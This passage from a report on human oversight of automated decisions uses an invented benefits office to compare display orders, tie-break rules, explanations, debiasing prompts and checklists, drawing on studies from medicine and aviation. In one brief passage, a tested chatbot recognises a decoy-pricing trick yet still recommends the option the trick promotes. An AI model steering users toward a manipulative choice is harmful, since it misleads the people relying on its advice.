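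The AI was wrong on 7.5% of the pairs, so people caught about 72% of its errors when advice was shown at once and 62% when it was selective. They rejected a right answer in 5.58% of decisions with immediate advice and 4.01% with selective advice. Selective advice therefore led to fewer wrong overrides but also fewer caught errors, the reverse of the trade-off that Kokje and colleagues describe.

The difference arises from comparing how often people followed the advice they saw. With selective advice, people saw only answers they had already disagreed with, so they were bound to follow fewer of them. The catch rates are rough, since each person met only three wrong AI answers under each arrangement. If the office chooses selective display, its second readers should still check a sample of the files where the caseworker and the system agreed.

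### Separate judgements and a tie-break

Another option is for nobody to see the recommendation before deciding. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a rule they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This removes anchoring on the AI's answer. It also avoids the problem Fogliato and colleagues found with radiologists, who were reluctant to change their initial answers, because nobody has to revise their own answer.

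Berger and colleagues calculated what the rule would have produced for every possible pair of people, using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and the likelihood of rearrest. They did not test it with working teams. On average, the rule was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

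The rule is less attractive if the main aim is to catch the AI's errors. Compared with giving advice, it raised accuracy by 10.4 points when the AI was right but lowered it by 11.9 points when the AI was wrong. It did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

People who saw advice that contradicted their first answer usually kept that answer. They adopted the advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and rejected it in 80% of those where it was wrong. The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but sided against it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. They had not seen the AI's answer, so when they sided with it wrongly, they had made the same mistake independently. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) likewise reports that the method's success appears to depend on people and AI making unrelated errors.

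Accuracy also depends on who breaks the tie. In five of the datasets, the weakest third of decision-makers had results 17 points more accurate when paired with a tie-breaker from the strongest third than when given AI advice. The office could therefore reserve its senior caseworkers for files on which a junior colleague and the system disagree.

### The choices at the benefits office

Suppose the invented system only recommends granting or refusing a claim, and staff in the baseline week saw each recommendation as soon as they opened the file. Suppose also that without the recommendations they would be right 90% of the time, like the earlier caseworker who skims. Like her, they would then disagree with the system on 140 files and be right on 45 of them.

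If they record their own decision first, the result depends on what they do about those 140 files. One row of the table uses the rates from Berger and colleagues' data, in which people seldom changed their minds. Another uses the rates from the earlier table of first judgements, in which the invented caseworker changed her mind more often. The last two rows show separate judgements with a tie-break. The first of these assumes that the tie-breaker is also right 90% of the time and makes unrelated mistakes, and the second uses the rates Berger and colleagues found.

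| Arrangement | Errors caught (of 50) | Right ones overturned (of 950) | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation shown at once | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Own decision first, staff seldom change their minds | 36 | 63 | 77 |
| Own decision first, staff often change their minds | 27 | 19 | 42 |
| Tie-break, unrelated mistakes | 41 | 10 | 19 |
| Tie-break, shared mistakes | 21 | 28 | 57 |

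Asking for a decision first could catch 6 more errors a week but produce 33 more wrong overrides, and the office would then send out more wrong decisions than if nobody reviewed the recommendations. If staff change their minds readily, the office would send out fewer wrong decisions but catch fewer of the system's errors. It is unclear which case is closer to the truth, but the benefits system is right more often than the AI in Berger and colleagues' data, so caseworkers might learn to give way to it more often. The office can find out by running both orders on similar files and recording how often staff switch.

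The two tie-break rows differ only in how the second caseworker decides, but an office would send out three times as many wrong decisions under one arrangement as under the other. An office that estimated the benefit by multiplying error rates would expect the lower number, so it could underestimate its wrong decisions by a factor of three.

Reading the payslips carefully matters more than whether the caseworker sees the recommendation before or after she decides. A caseworker who reads them and is right 99% of the time would catch about 40 of the 50 errors and overturn only about 6 correct recommendations, even if she seldom changes her mind. The office could therefore ask her to enter the monthly income from the payslips before the recommendation appears. She would have to open them to do that, but she could click "grant" or "refuse" without reading anything.

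### What explanations add

Developers often add explanations to recommendations so that supervisors can spot faulty reasoning. If the screen shows that the system refused a claim because of high monthly income, a caseworker might notice that the system counted a back payment as part of that income. This only works if she examines the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely examine explanations case by case and instead form a general view of how competent the AI is. Just having an explanation on the screen can make the AI look more competent.

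*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), gives a more favourable result. 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or more scans. Some worked without help. The others saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

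Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis alone. Part of this advantage may come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and still found an advantage. But when they compared only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94% with the reasoning and 90% with the diagnosis alone, and the difference was no longer significant. That comparison left out the cases where the formats differed most, so it doesn't rule out an effect of the reasoning.

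The results for wrong diagnoses are more relevant to a supervisor. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time when it came alone, so the reasoning did not clearly help them resist a mistake. When they saw a list of five diagnoses, they followed a wrong top diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. These rates come from only a few cases in each format, but they are a reason not to assume that a list of alternatives will make people more critical.

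An explanation can also have opposite effects on the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues gave 200 people an online price-classification task with AI recommendations, with or without explanations. People who found the system more transparent trusted its competence more and assigned it more of the responsibility, and both of these went with following wrong recommendations more often. Apart from these two links, people who found the system more transparent were less likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong recommendation. The experimenters varied only the explanations, so the roles of trust and responsibility are less certain than the effect of the explanations on how transparent the system seemed.

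Explained advice did not generally beat separate judgements either. In Berger and colleagues' analysis, the tie-break rule was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained advice. It was less accurate in three, all from a task where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were right only 51% of the time on their own.

For the benefits office, the most useful explanation is probably one that a caseworker can check against the file, such as "Income of €2,400 in March, from this payslip". If she sees only "high income, 93% confidence", she mainly has to trust the system.

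### When people give the system too little weight

Measures against overreliance can make people more likely to reject good advice. Berger and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others to support the view that AI advice tends to improve people's decisions, but Buçinca and colleagues write that people with AI advice usually still do worse than the AI alone. This may be partly because people reject too much good advice.

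Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when its predictions were confident and fell when they were uncertain. Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their diagnoses.

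The pattern in their answers fits two mistakes, giving the AI's prediction too little weight and treating it as independent of their own reading although both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that underweighting the AI could not, by itself, make its predictions harmful. Treating the two judgements as independent could, because people then count the same evidence twice.

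Suppose a payslip is smudged, and a caseworker and the system would each read the income on it correctly four times out of five. If the claim was equally likely to qualify or not before anyone read the payslip, one reading that it qualifies gives odds of 4 to 1 that it does, or 80%. Two independent readings that agree would give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the caseworker and the system always make the same mistakes, their agreement adds nothing and the chance is still 80%. A caseworker who feels 94% sure anyway will see less reason to telephone the employer.

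Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment underused the AI for a different reason. They were overconfident in their own judgment, although they gave the AI's assessment about the right weight. If caseworkers are like them, showing caseworkers how often they are wrong would help more than telling them how accurate the system is.

### Dividing the cases between person and machine

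The radiology study concludes that, unless people learn to combine the two sources properly, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. The fact-checking experiment provides a way to decide which. If the AI gives a statement a probability x of being true, and its probabilities are accurate, then the AI alone will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is the probability that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. The organisation should automate the case when

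max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

For example, if the AI is 95% sure and people who see that figure are right 90% of the time, human review makes the result worse. If the AI is 55% sure and people who see that figure are right 70% of the time, the case should go to a person.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated V from one round of the experiment, used it to predict the accuracy of five arrangements, and tested the predictions in a second round. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. The best arrangement automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest along with the AI's assessment, although hiding the assessment worked about as well. When people had to decide every case, they did better with the assessment, and a signal with only three levels was about as good as an exact probability.

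The best division of work between people and AI changes as AI improves. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. That estimate is for statements that lay people check online, so it is weak evidence about benefit claims, for which a caseworker can telephone the claimant.

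Suppose the benefits system rates 600 of its 1,000 recommendations as high-confidence, and only 6 of its 50 errors are among them. If the office sends those 600 letters without review and staff work as before on the other 400 files, they will catch about 26 of the remaining 44 errors and overturn about 11 correct recommendations. The office will then send out 35 wrong decisions instead of 50. But 24 of those 35 will be the system's own errors, compared with 20 of the 50 before.

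To bring that number back to 20, staff would have to catch 30 of the 44 errors, or 68%. This seems achievable, because they would have two and a half times as long for each file, but the office would need to test it. The office could also automate only the recommendations to grant a claim, so that a person still reads every refusal. The law may require at least this much human review.

Automating the confident cases is safe only while the system's confidence is accurate. After the April change to the savings limit, an outdated system could apply the old limit as confidently as before, and no caseworker would see the files. A second reader should check a random 50 of the 600 every week. She would find about one error every two weeks at the usual 1% error rate, but about five in the first week if the rule change raised the rate to 10%.

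## Questioning a judgement while the case is open

Whichever order the office chooses for its screen, some caseworkers will reach a wrong judgement and feel sure of it. They can still correct it before the letter goes out if something makes them doubt it. Psychologists and medical educators have developed several techniques for prompting that doubt. These apply to a single case that someone is about to decide, whereas a pre-mortem examines a whole plan in advance.

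### Techniques for a single file

Suppose the system recommends refusing a claim because the claimant earned €2,400 in March, and the caseworker is inclined to agree. If selective accessibility is affecting her judgement, she has thought mainly of facts that support the refusal, such as a full-time contract and a partner who works. To find facts that don't support it, she has to look for them specifically.

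A reviewer who thinks a claimant doesn't qualify can question that judgement by considering the opposite. She assumes that the claimant does qualify, looks for reasons why, and may notice that the February payslip shows only €1,300. She can also name another explanation for the €2,400, such as a back payment, a bonus or a month of overtime. Or she can ask what evidence would change her decision and then look for it. An April payslip for €1,300 would probably be enough.

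In a diagnostic pause, the caseworker stops and reviews the case before committing to a decision. She could spend the pause thinking of more reasons to refuse, so it usually comes with one of the other questions. A devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favoured answer, gives her contrary evidence that she didn't have to recall herself.

### Asking for the opposite or asking for fairness

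Managers who worry about bias often ask people to be fair. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared that request with a more specific one. In one of its two experiments, described in *How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017), people with strong views on the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. The researchers told some to be objective and weigh the evidence like a judge or juror. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had pointed the other way.

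People who tried to be fair still thought the evidence supported their own side, as participants had in an earlier version of the experiment. People who considered the opposite no longer rated the studies that agreed with them more highly, and their views did not become more extreme. Considering the opposite also worked better in the other experiment, which looked at how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In both experiments, it helped even when the researchers gave no instruction to do this and only made the opposite possibility more noticeable in the materials.

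Telling caseworkers to review each recommendation impartially may therefore achieve little. But the participants in the first experiment were defending beliefs they already held strongly. A caseworker has no such attachment to a stranger's claim, so she may have less bias to correct.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suggested that people may become too sure of an answer because they search their memory in a way that favours their tentative answer, or because they rely mostly on supporting evidence when they judge how confident to be. Listing arguments against their answer made people less confident in it.

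### Counter-arguments and the price of a car

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000, *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*) tested the technique on experts at their workplaces. A researcher posing as a customer took a dented ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 German mechanics and dealers and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told half of them that he thought the car should sell for 2,800 marks, and the other half that it should sell for 5,000. He asked whether his figure was too high or too low, then asked for their own estimate. Before they gave it, he told half of each group that a friend disagreed with his figure, and asked what arguments there were against it.

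| Price the customer mentioned | Average estimate, no counter-arguments | Average estimate after counter-arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap between the estimates | 1,043 | 347 |

The gap shrank by two-thirds when experts gave counter-arguments, although each average comes from only 15 experts. Hearing that the friend disagreed may have caused some of the effect. Experts who gave more arguments against the high price tended to give lower estimates, which suggests that the arguments mattered too. But this link was weak, and it did not appear for the low price.

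A smaller anchoring effect also doesn't necessarily mean a better estimate. An independent expert thought a dealer would buy the car for 3,300 marks and sell it for 4,500. Counter-arguments brought both groups' average estimates closer to 3,300 marks, but moved the estimates of experts who had heard the high price further from 4,500.

In another experiment, 31 students estimated the chances of two political events after seeing a figure of 20% or 80% that they believed was random. Those who listed arguments that an event would happen gave higher estimates, and those who listed arguments against it gave lower ones, whichever figure they had seen. People therefore move towards the side they have to argue for, and Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgement.

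If the screen showed the question "Why might this claimant qualify?" before every refusal, caseworkers would probably grant more claims, including some they should refuse. The benefits office should take this risk seriously because 950 of its 1,000 recommendations are right.

### Why ten reasons can be worse than two

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that listing many reasons for doubt can be less useful than listing a few. They were studying hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once we know it. In one experiment, 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most of them were told who had won, and some of these then listed ways in which the other side could have won. All the students then estimated how likely a victory for one side had been, and those who knew the result were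 asked to ignore it.

| What the students knew and listed | Average estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Did not know who won | 48% |
| Knew who won, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew who won, asked for 2 thoughts | 54% |
| Knew who won, asked for 10 thoughts | 68% |

Students asked to list ten thoughts managed about nine and found it difficult. They seem to have concluded that there couldn't be many alternatives if they were so hard to find. The evidence for asking for two thoughts is weaker, because the estimates of students asked for two did not differ significantly from those of students who listed nothing.

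A later pair of studies, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, found that making a long list no longer backfired when people blamed the difficulty of making it on their own lack of knowledge. A caseworker who can't think of a reason to grant a claim might similarly ask whether she knows the rule well enough.

A reviewer given a form with ten blank lines for reasons against a refusal might fill in only two and become more confident in the refusal. Sometimes that confidence is justified. Finding nothing against the refusal is real evidence for it if she has read every document, but much weaker evidence if she has only searched her memory.

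### Structured reflection in medicine

Doctors have tested a more thorough procedure called deliberate or structured reflection, developed by Mamede and colleagues. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes the steps. The doctor gives an initial diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that contradict it, and any she would expect but cannot see. She repeats this for alternative diagnoses before making a final choice.

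The list of missing findings would be particularly useful in the benefits office. If €2,400 is the claimant's normal monthly pay, the payslips for February and April should show about the same amount. A caseworker who only looks for documents that contradict the recommendation may not notice that one of these payslips is missing.

*Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* cites two reviews that found deliberate reflection to be among the most effective ways to improve diagnosis. In a dermatology experiment, *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, students who used it became more accurate, but their confidence did not become a better guide to whether they were right.

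Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) had a less encouraging result in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*. They gave 186 medical students four written cases. Some students stated only their first impression, while others worked through a reflection table that asked for two or six alternative diagnoses.

| Group | First diagnosis right | Final diagnosis right | Right diagnosis somewhere on the list |
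|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Reflection, two alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Reflection, six alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

The groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. Students who reflected often thought of the right diagnosis but did not choose it. When they changed their minds, they corrected 30 wrong diagnoses and abandoned 40 right ones. Asking for six alternatives had little advantage over asking for two, partly because students given six spaces filled only about three. Their confidence didn't rise, as it might have if the long list had backfired in the way Sanna and colleagues describe.

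Lambe and colleagues suggest that students already reason slowly and analytically, so reflection adds little. They also note that earlier studies found a benefit mainly for complex cases, whereas none of their four cases involved a second diagnosis. The written cases may also have made the choice harder, because the students couldn't order another test. Naming a second explanation is probably most useful when the person can check it. A caseworker who thinks of a back payment, for example, can look at the April payslip or telephone the employer.

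### Trials of training and pauses

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the screen forced people to think before they saw the advice. Medical teachers instead use the term "cognitive forcing strategy" for a habit of self-questioning that doctors learn and must remember to use. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) taught such strategies to 145 medical students in a 90-minute seminar and compared them with 46 who had no seminar (*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*). The students took a test more than three weeks later.

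On cases with two conditions, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for the second. On cases with an uncommon condition that resembled a common one, 45% of each group found the uncommon one. Sherbino and colleagues also included cases with only one condition, to see whether training made students search too much. On these, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others named a second condition that did not exist. Neither difference was significant. Both groups evidently had trouble telling when a second diagnosis was warranted, and more suspicion would not have solved that problem.

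Sherbino and colleagues did not assign students at random, and their sample was too small to detect differences below about 20 percentage points. But their result agrees with a later review by Norman (2016), *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, which concludes that teaching people to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their medical knowledge has small but consistent benefits. A caseworker may likewise gain more from knowing how a back payment appears on a payslip than from knowing the term "anchoring". However, *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial on diagnosing bipolar disorder in children, in which mental health professionals trained in cognitive errors and ways to counter them made fewer mistakes on written cases.

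In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested a pause that people did not have to remember to take. After each of ten online cases, half of the participants, mostly doctors, had to answer prompts whose first letters spelled SLOW: whether they were sure, what was lacking, what the opposite might be and what the worst case was. These participants solved 2.8 cases on average, compared with 3.1 for those without the prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

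Three-quarters of the participants dropped out, leaving only 37 in each group. Those who had the prompts took about 25 minutes in total, compared with 23 for the others, so some may have clicked through without thinking. In separate interviews, doctors tried the tool while thinking aloud, and O'Sullivan and Schofield judged that their plans for patients became safer. The doctors also liked the tool, but approval was again a poor guide to accuracy.

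### Devil's advocates and real dissent

An organisation can also assign somebody to disagree, but this seems to work less well than having a colleague who actually disagrees. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that a sincere dissenter prompted other people to produce more and better solutions than someone playing the role did. People can probably dismiss an argument more easily when they know the speaker was assigned to make it.

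The office can get real dissent from the tie-break arrangement described earlier, in which a second caseworker decides disputed files without seeing the recommendation. If she reaches a different answer from the first caseworker, she has her own reasons, and the two can compare the documents they relied on. Asking her to argue against a decision she agrees with would take as much of her time and might produce only objections that neither of them believes.

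### A chatbot that asks questions

A language model can also act as the critic on every case, at little cost. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation, tested something similar in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). It gave 3,793 British and American adults problems designed to trigger four well-known biases. Some participants had no AI, while others had to send at least one message to a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Flash before they could answer. The chatbot gave one group direct advice, but with another it withheld answers and asked questions such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?"

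Direct advice greatly reduced three of the four biases. In the anchoring problem, people estimated how many babies are born each day in the United States after seeing a random figure of 100 or 50,000. The higher figure raised the median estimate by about 24,000 without AI and by about 2,000 with direct advice. The questioning chatbot did not significantly reduce any of the four.

Direct advice made the remaining bias worse. In the problem that tested for it, a magazine offered an expensive subscription next to an inferior one at the same price, which can make the better one look like a bargain. When BIT tried out the chatbot, it sometimes identified this trick but still recommended the subscription that the trick was meant to sell. People appear to have followed the advice whether it was good or bad, which is overreliance if they could have recognised the bad advice.

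Only 65% of the people assigned to the questioning chatbot finished the experiment, compared with 94% of those without AI. BIT warns that some results could shrink or reverse if the people who left differed enough from those who stayed. No one in the experiment had to supervise an AI system. A randomised trial registered as NCT07328815 is closer to that situation, because it concerns a nudge for physicians who use language models.

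The chatbot's questions were also very general. "What are we assuming?" could apply to any problem, whereas a caseworker asked "Does the April payslip show the same income?" would know which document to check. A language model might be able to write specific questions like that for each file, but BIT did not test this.

### Three questions for the benefits office

None of these studies shows that questioning a judgement helps people who supervise an automated system catch more of its errors. But they suggest that if the office tries the technique, it should ask for only a few reasons, word the questions so that the caseworker has to look at the file, and avoid pushing her towards a particular answer.

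1. If this decision were wrong, which document would show it, and what does that document say?
2. What is one other explanation for the fact that decided the case, and how can I check it?
3. Would I accept this evidence if it pointed to the opposite decision?

The questions refer to "this decision", so they work equally well whether she accepts or overrides a recommendation. For the €2,400, she might answer the first with "April payslip, €1,300" and the second with "back payment, confirmed by the employer". When the decision is a payment amount, she can give one reason it may be too high and one reason it may be too low.

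She should change her decision only if a document or a reply from someone who knows the facts supports the change, not merely because she can imagine a back payment. Without this rule, she could behave like the students who thought of more diagnoses and then abandoned more right answers than wrong ones.

### Which files are worth the time

Answering the questions on all 1,000 files at three minutes each would take 50 hours a week. The office can instead choose files by how many wrong decisions they are likely to contain. In the baseline week, staff accepted 940 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and made 60 overrides, 30 of them wrong. In the earlier example, the system's 400 less confident recommendations contained 44 of its 50 errors. At their usual rates, staff would accept about 363 of those 400, including 18 wrong ones.

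Suppose the questions lead staff to correct half of the wrong decisions, which is a generous assumption given the medical results. The last column shows how many right decisions the questions could also lead staff to overturn before the gain disappeared.

| Files on which staff answer the questions | Files | Wrong decisions among them | Hours a week | Right decisions they could spoil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
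| All accepted recommendations | 940 | 20 | 47 | 10 of 920 (1.1%) |
| Accepted recommendations with low confidence | 363 | 18 | 18 | 9 of 345 (2.6%) |
| All overrides | 60 | 30 | 3 | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Overrides are the best place to start, because half of them are wrong and questioning them would take only three hours a week. But if only overrides required extra work, staff would have a reason to accept more recommendations. The office should therefore also use the questions on accepted recommendations with low confidence, which would bring the total to about 21 hours a week. If it can't spare that much time, it could limit the second group to refusals.

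An office that records first decisions can narrow the selection further, to cases where the caseworker switched to the system's answer. The caseworker in the earlier example did this in 94 cases a week, and the system was wrong in 18 of them. Checking those 94 would take less than five hours, but it would miss the 5 cases in which she and the system made the same mistake.

The office can test whether "half" is realistic by showing the questions on a random half of the eligible files for several weeks. Second readers who don't know which files had the questions can then look for missed errors and wrong overrides, and the office can compare the two groups.

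## Writing a checklist that gets used

The three questions take about three minutes a file, so the office has time to use them on only some of its cases. A short checklist takes less time, so staff could use it on far more. Airlines and hospitals have long used checklists, and people in both sometimes complete one without checking anything.

### Which failures a checklist can prevent

Checklists mainly prevent people from forgetting steps. Gross, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, describes them as a remedy for steps that crews omit because they are distracted, tired, overloaded or complacent. A checklist can also prompt a cross-check that people know about but skip, such as comparing a recommendation with the payslips.

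A checklist does less against anchoring or strong automation bias, because a caseworker can complete every step and still read what she finds as support for the recommendation. Showing her contrary evidence may not be enough. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on one of the cockpit experiments with students, Skitka found that participants believed their computer aid gave correct instructions only about 82% of the time. Even so, all but one of them followed at least one of the six instructions that their fully reliable gauges contradicted.

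The wording of an item therefore matters. The officers of the Royal Majesty could truthfully have ticked "position checked" every hour, because they were plotting the position from the GPS that often. An item such as "write down the Loran-C position and its distance from the GPS position" would have made them check an independent source. A checklist can probably reduce anchoring only if at least one item makes the supervisor look for evidence against the answer she already has.

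### Two ways of using a list

People follow a read-then-do list like a recipe, carrying out each item before reading the next. With a do-then-confirm list, they do the work in their usual way, then use the list to confirm the most important steps. Airlines mostly use do-then-confirm lists for routine flying. One pilot reads out an item, both look at the control, and the other states its setting.

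Degani and Wiener (1990) explain in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* that pilots who do the work first and then check it against a list have two safeguards, because they can catch mistakes with the list and also check each other. A read-then-do list lacks the first safeguard, so a crew that skips an item after an interruption may never notice.

Routine and emergency lists also fail in different ways. Short-haul pilots go through routine lists three to ten times a day and can come to see them as redundant. Pilots seldom need an emergency list and take it seriously when they do, but they have to follow it under stress. According to Burian, these lists often combine actions with background information and decision points that direct the crew to the part that fits their situation.

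The benefits office would want a do-then-confirm list for ordinary claims, because its caseworkers already know how to review a file. A read-then-do list would suit a rare event, such as discovering that the system is still applying last year's savings limit. Unlike a pilot, a caseworker works alone, so nobody hears her answers or looks at the payslip with her. She needs to write down her answers so that someone else can compare them with the file.

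### How pilots complete a list without checking

Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one American airline without telling them what the study was about. They also interviewed pilots from seven airlines and read reports of accidents and incidents. Their study shows how checklists fail, but they did not calculate how often each kind of failure occurred.

Some pilots answered from memory. On several night flights, a pilot took out the checklist card but did not turn on a light to read it. Other pilots touched the card without removing it from its slot. When crews were busy, the responding pilot often gave the correct answer as soon as he heard the item, without looking at the control. In 1988, Delta Air Lines flight 1141 crashed at Dallas–Fort Worth after its crew tried to take off without extending the flaps. The crew had given the right answers for the flaps, but the cockpit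 recording showed less than a second between the item and the reply.

Pilots can also look at a control and see the setting they expect. Many told Degani and Wiener that they had at some point looked at a wrong setting and seen it as correct. A pilot might see the flap handle at 5 degrees when it is at zero, because it was at 5 by that stage on every earlier flight. A caseworker has a similar reason to expect a payslip to match the screen, since the recommendation is right 19 times out of 20.

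An interruption can break the sequence of a checklist or leave a false memory of having finished a step, because each completed item is the cue for the next (AeroSafety World, 2008). The crew of Northwest flight 255 took off from Detroit in 1987 without extending the flaps, and the aircraft crashed. Northwest's pilots normally ran the taxi checklist within a minute or two of starting to move. On this flight, the crew were busy with new weather and runway information, and by the time they had dealt with it, they had passed the places that usually reminded them to start the checklist.

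Vague answers make all these mistakes easier. Berman and Dismukes (2010) describe a pilot who glances at the pressure gauge, takes a radio call, later answers "Checked" because he remembers the glance, and then collapses as the aircraft climbs. In a real incident quoted by Degani and Wiener, a crew answered "checked and set" when a speed setting was still left over from the previous landing, and they noticed only during the take-off run. Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots state the actual value whenever possible.

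Long checklists encourage shortcuts. Some crews called out several items at once and answered them in a batch, which removed the check on each one. One airline's DC-9 checklists had 81 items between engine start and take-off, and its pilots worried about poor discipline on short flights. Of two airlines that flew the Boeing 757, one required 13 items for the same phase and the other required 50. Degani and Wiener remark that legal departments will always want to include a doubtful item.

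Degani and Wiener recommend putting the most critical items near the beginning, so that people reach them before anything can interrupt, and making "checklist complete" the last item. They also cite estimates by Swain and Guttmann that nuclear plant operators omit about 1 item in 100 if they can't mark off completed items, and about 3 in 1,000 if they can. At those rates, if the benefits office used a six-item list on all 1,000 files each week, staff would skip about 60 items a week without a way to mark them off and about 18 with one.

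### The surgical studies

The best-known medical checklist is the World Health Organization's list for surgery. It has 19 items, which the team goes through before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards, in eight hospitals in richer and poorer countries. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison with over 200,000 operations in 101 hospitals.

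Neither study had a control group. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) used a stronger design in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. Surgical departments in two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist one after another in random order, so the researchers could compare departments that had it with those still waiting.

| Study | Deaths without checklist | Deaths with checklist | Complications without checklist | Complications with checklist |
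|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 1.6% | 1.0% | 19.9% | 11.5% |

Later articles report the fall in complications in the eight hospitals differently. *Surgical checklists* gives it as 36%, and *Degree of Observance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* as about 4%. Both figures describe the drop from 11% to 7%, the first as a proportion of the original rate and the second in percentage points.

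Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher. That range allows for a modest benefit from the checklist but is hard to reconcile with deaths falling by nearly half. In Norway, the fall in complications was significant, but the fall in deaths was not.

Poor implementation could explain the disappointing result in Ontario. Hospitals there reported using the checklist in almost all operations, but a team can complete the form without talking through the items, so a completion rate alone can't show how carefully the team used it. *Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list* refers to earlier studies in which teams knew about the checklist but often completed only part of it. The most common obstacle was resistance from individuals, particularly senior doctors. *Implementation of World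 Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization* describes a scale that researchers have since developed for rating the team's behaviour during the checklist.

The checklist may also have caused only part of the large effect in the eight hospitals. Without a control group, Haynes and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of other improvements made at the same time, or of staff taking more care because researchers were recording their results. The hospitals also had plenty of room to improve. The researchers tracked six basic safety measures, and teams carried out all six in only 34% of operations before the checklist and 57% afterwards.

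The Ontario study also lacked a control group, but its size makes chance a less likely explanation for its results. It relied on routine hospital records, which probably missed some complications. A review by Bergs, Hellings and colleagues (2014), *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effect of the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist on Postoperative Complications*, combined seven studies and found 41% fewer complications and 23% fewer deaths with the checklist, but it came too early to include the Ontario study. Based on these studies, the checklist probably prevents complications where teams use it properly, but its effect on deaths remains uncertain.

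A simulator trial provides good evidence that emergency checklists reduce missed steps. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013) had 17 operating-theatre teams handle 106 simulated crises, such as a cardiac arrest. Each team had checklists for a random half of its crises and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 6% of the essential steps with the checklists and 23% without them. The random assignment supports the conclusion that the checklists caused the difference, although the trial involved no real patients.

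Most items on the surgical checklist concern facts with definite answers, such as the patient's identity or whether someone has given an antibiotic. The studies support using a checklist to make sure caseworkers open the payslips. They are weaker evidence that a checklist would help a caseworker who has read the payslips and is deciding whether to overrule the system.

### General advice and specific alternatives

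Diagnosis is closer to the caseworker's task because a doctor has to interpret evidence as well as complete steps. Some diagnostic checklists give general advice on reasoning, such as a reminder to consider whether a first impression has been misleading. Others list specific diagnoses that could explain a patient's main symptom.

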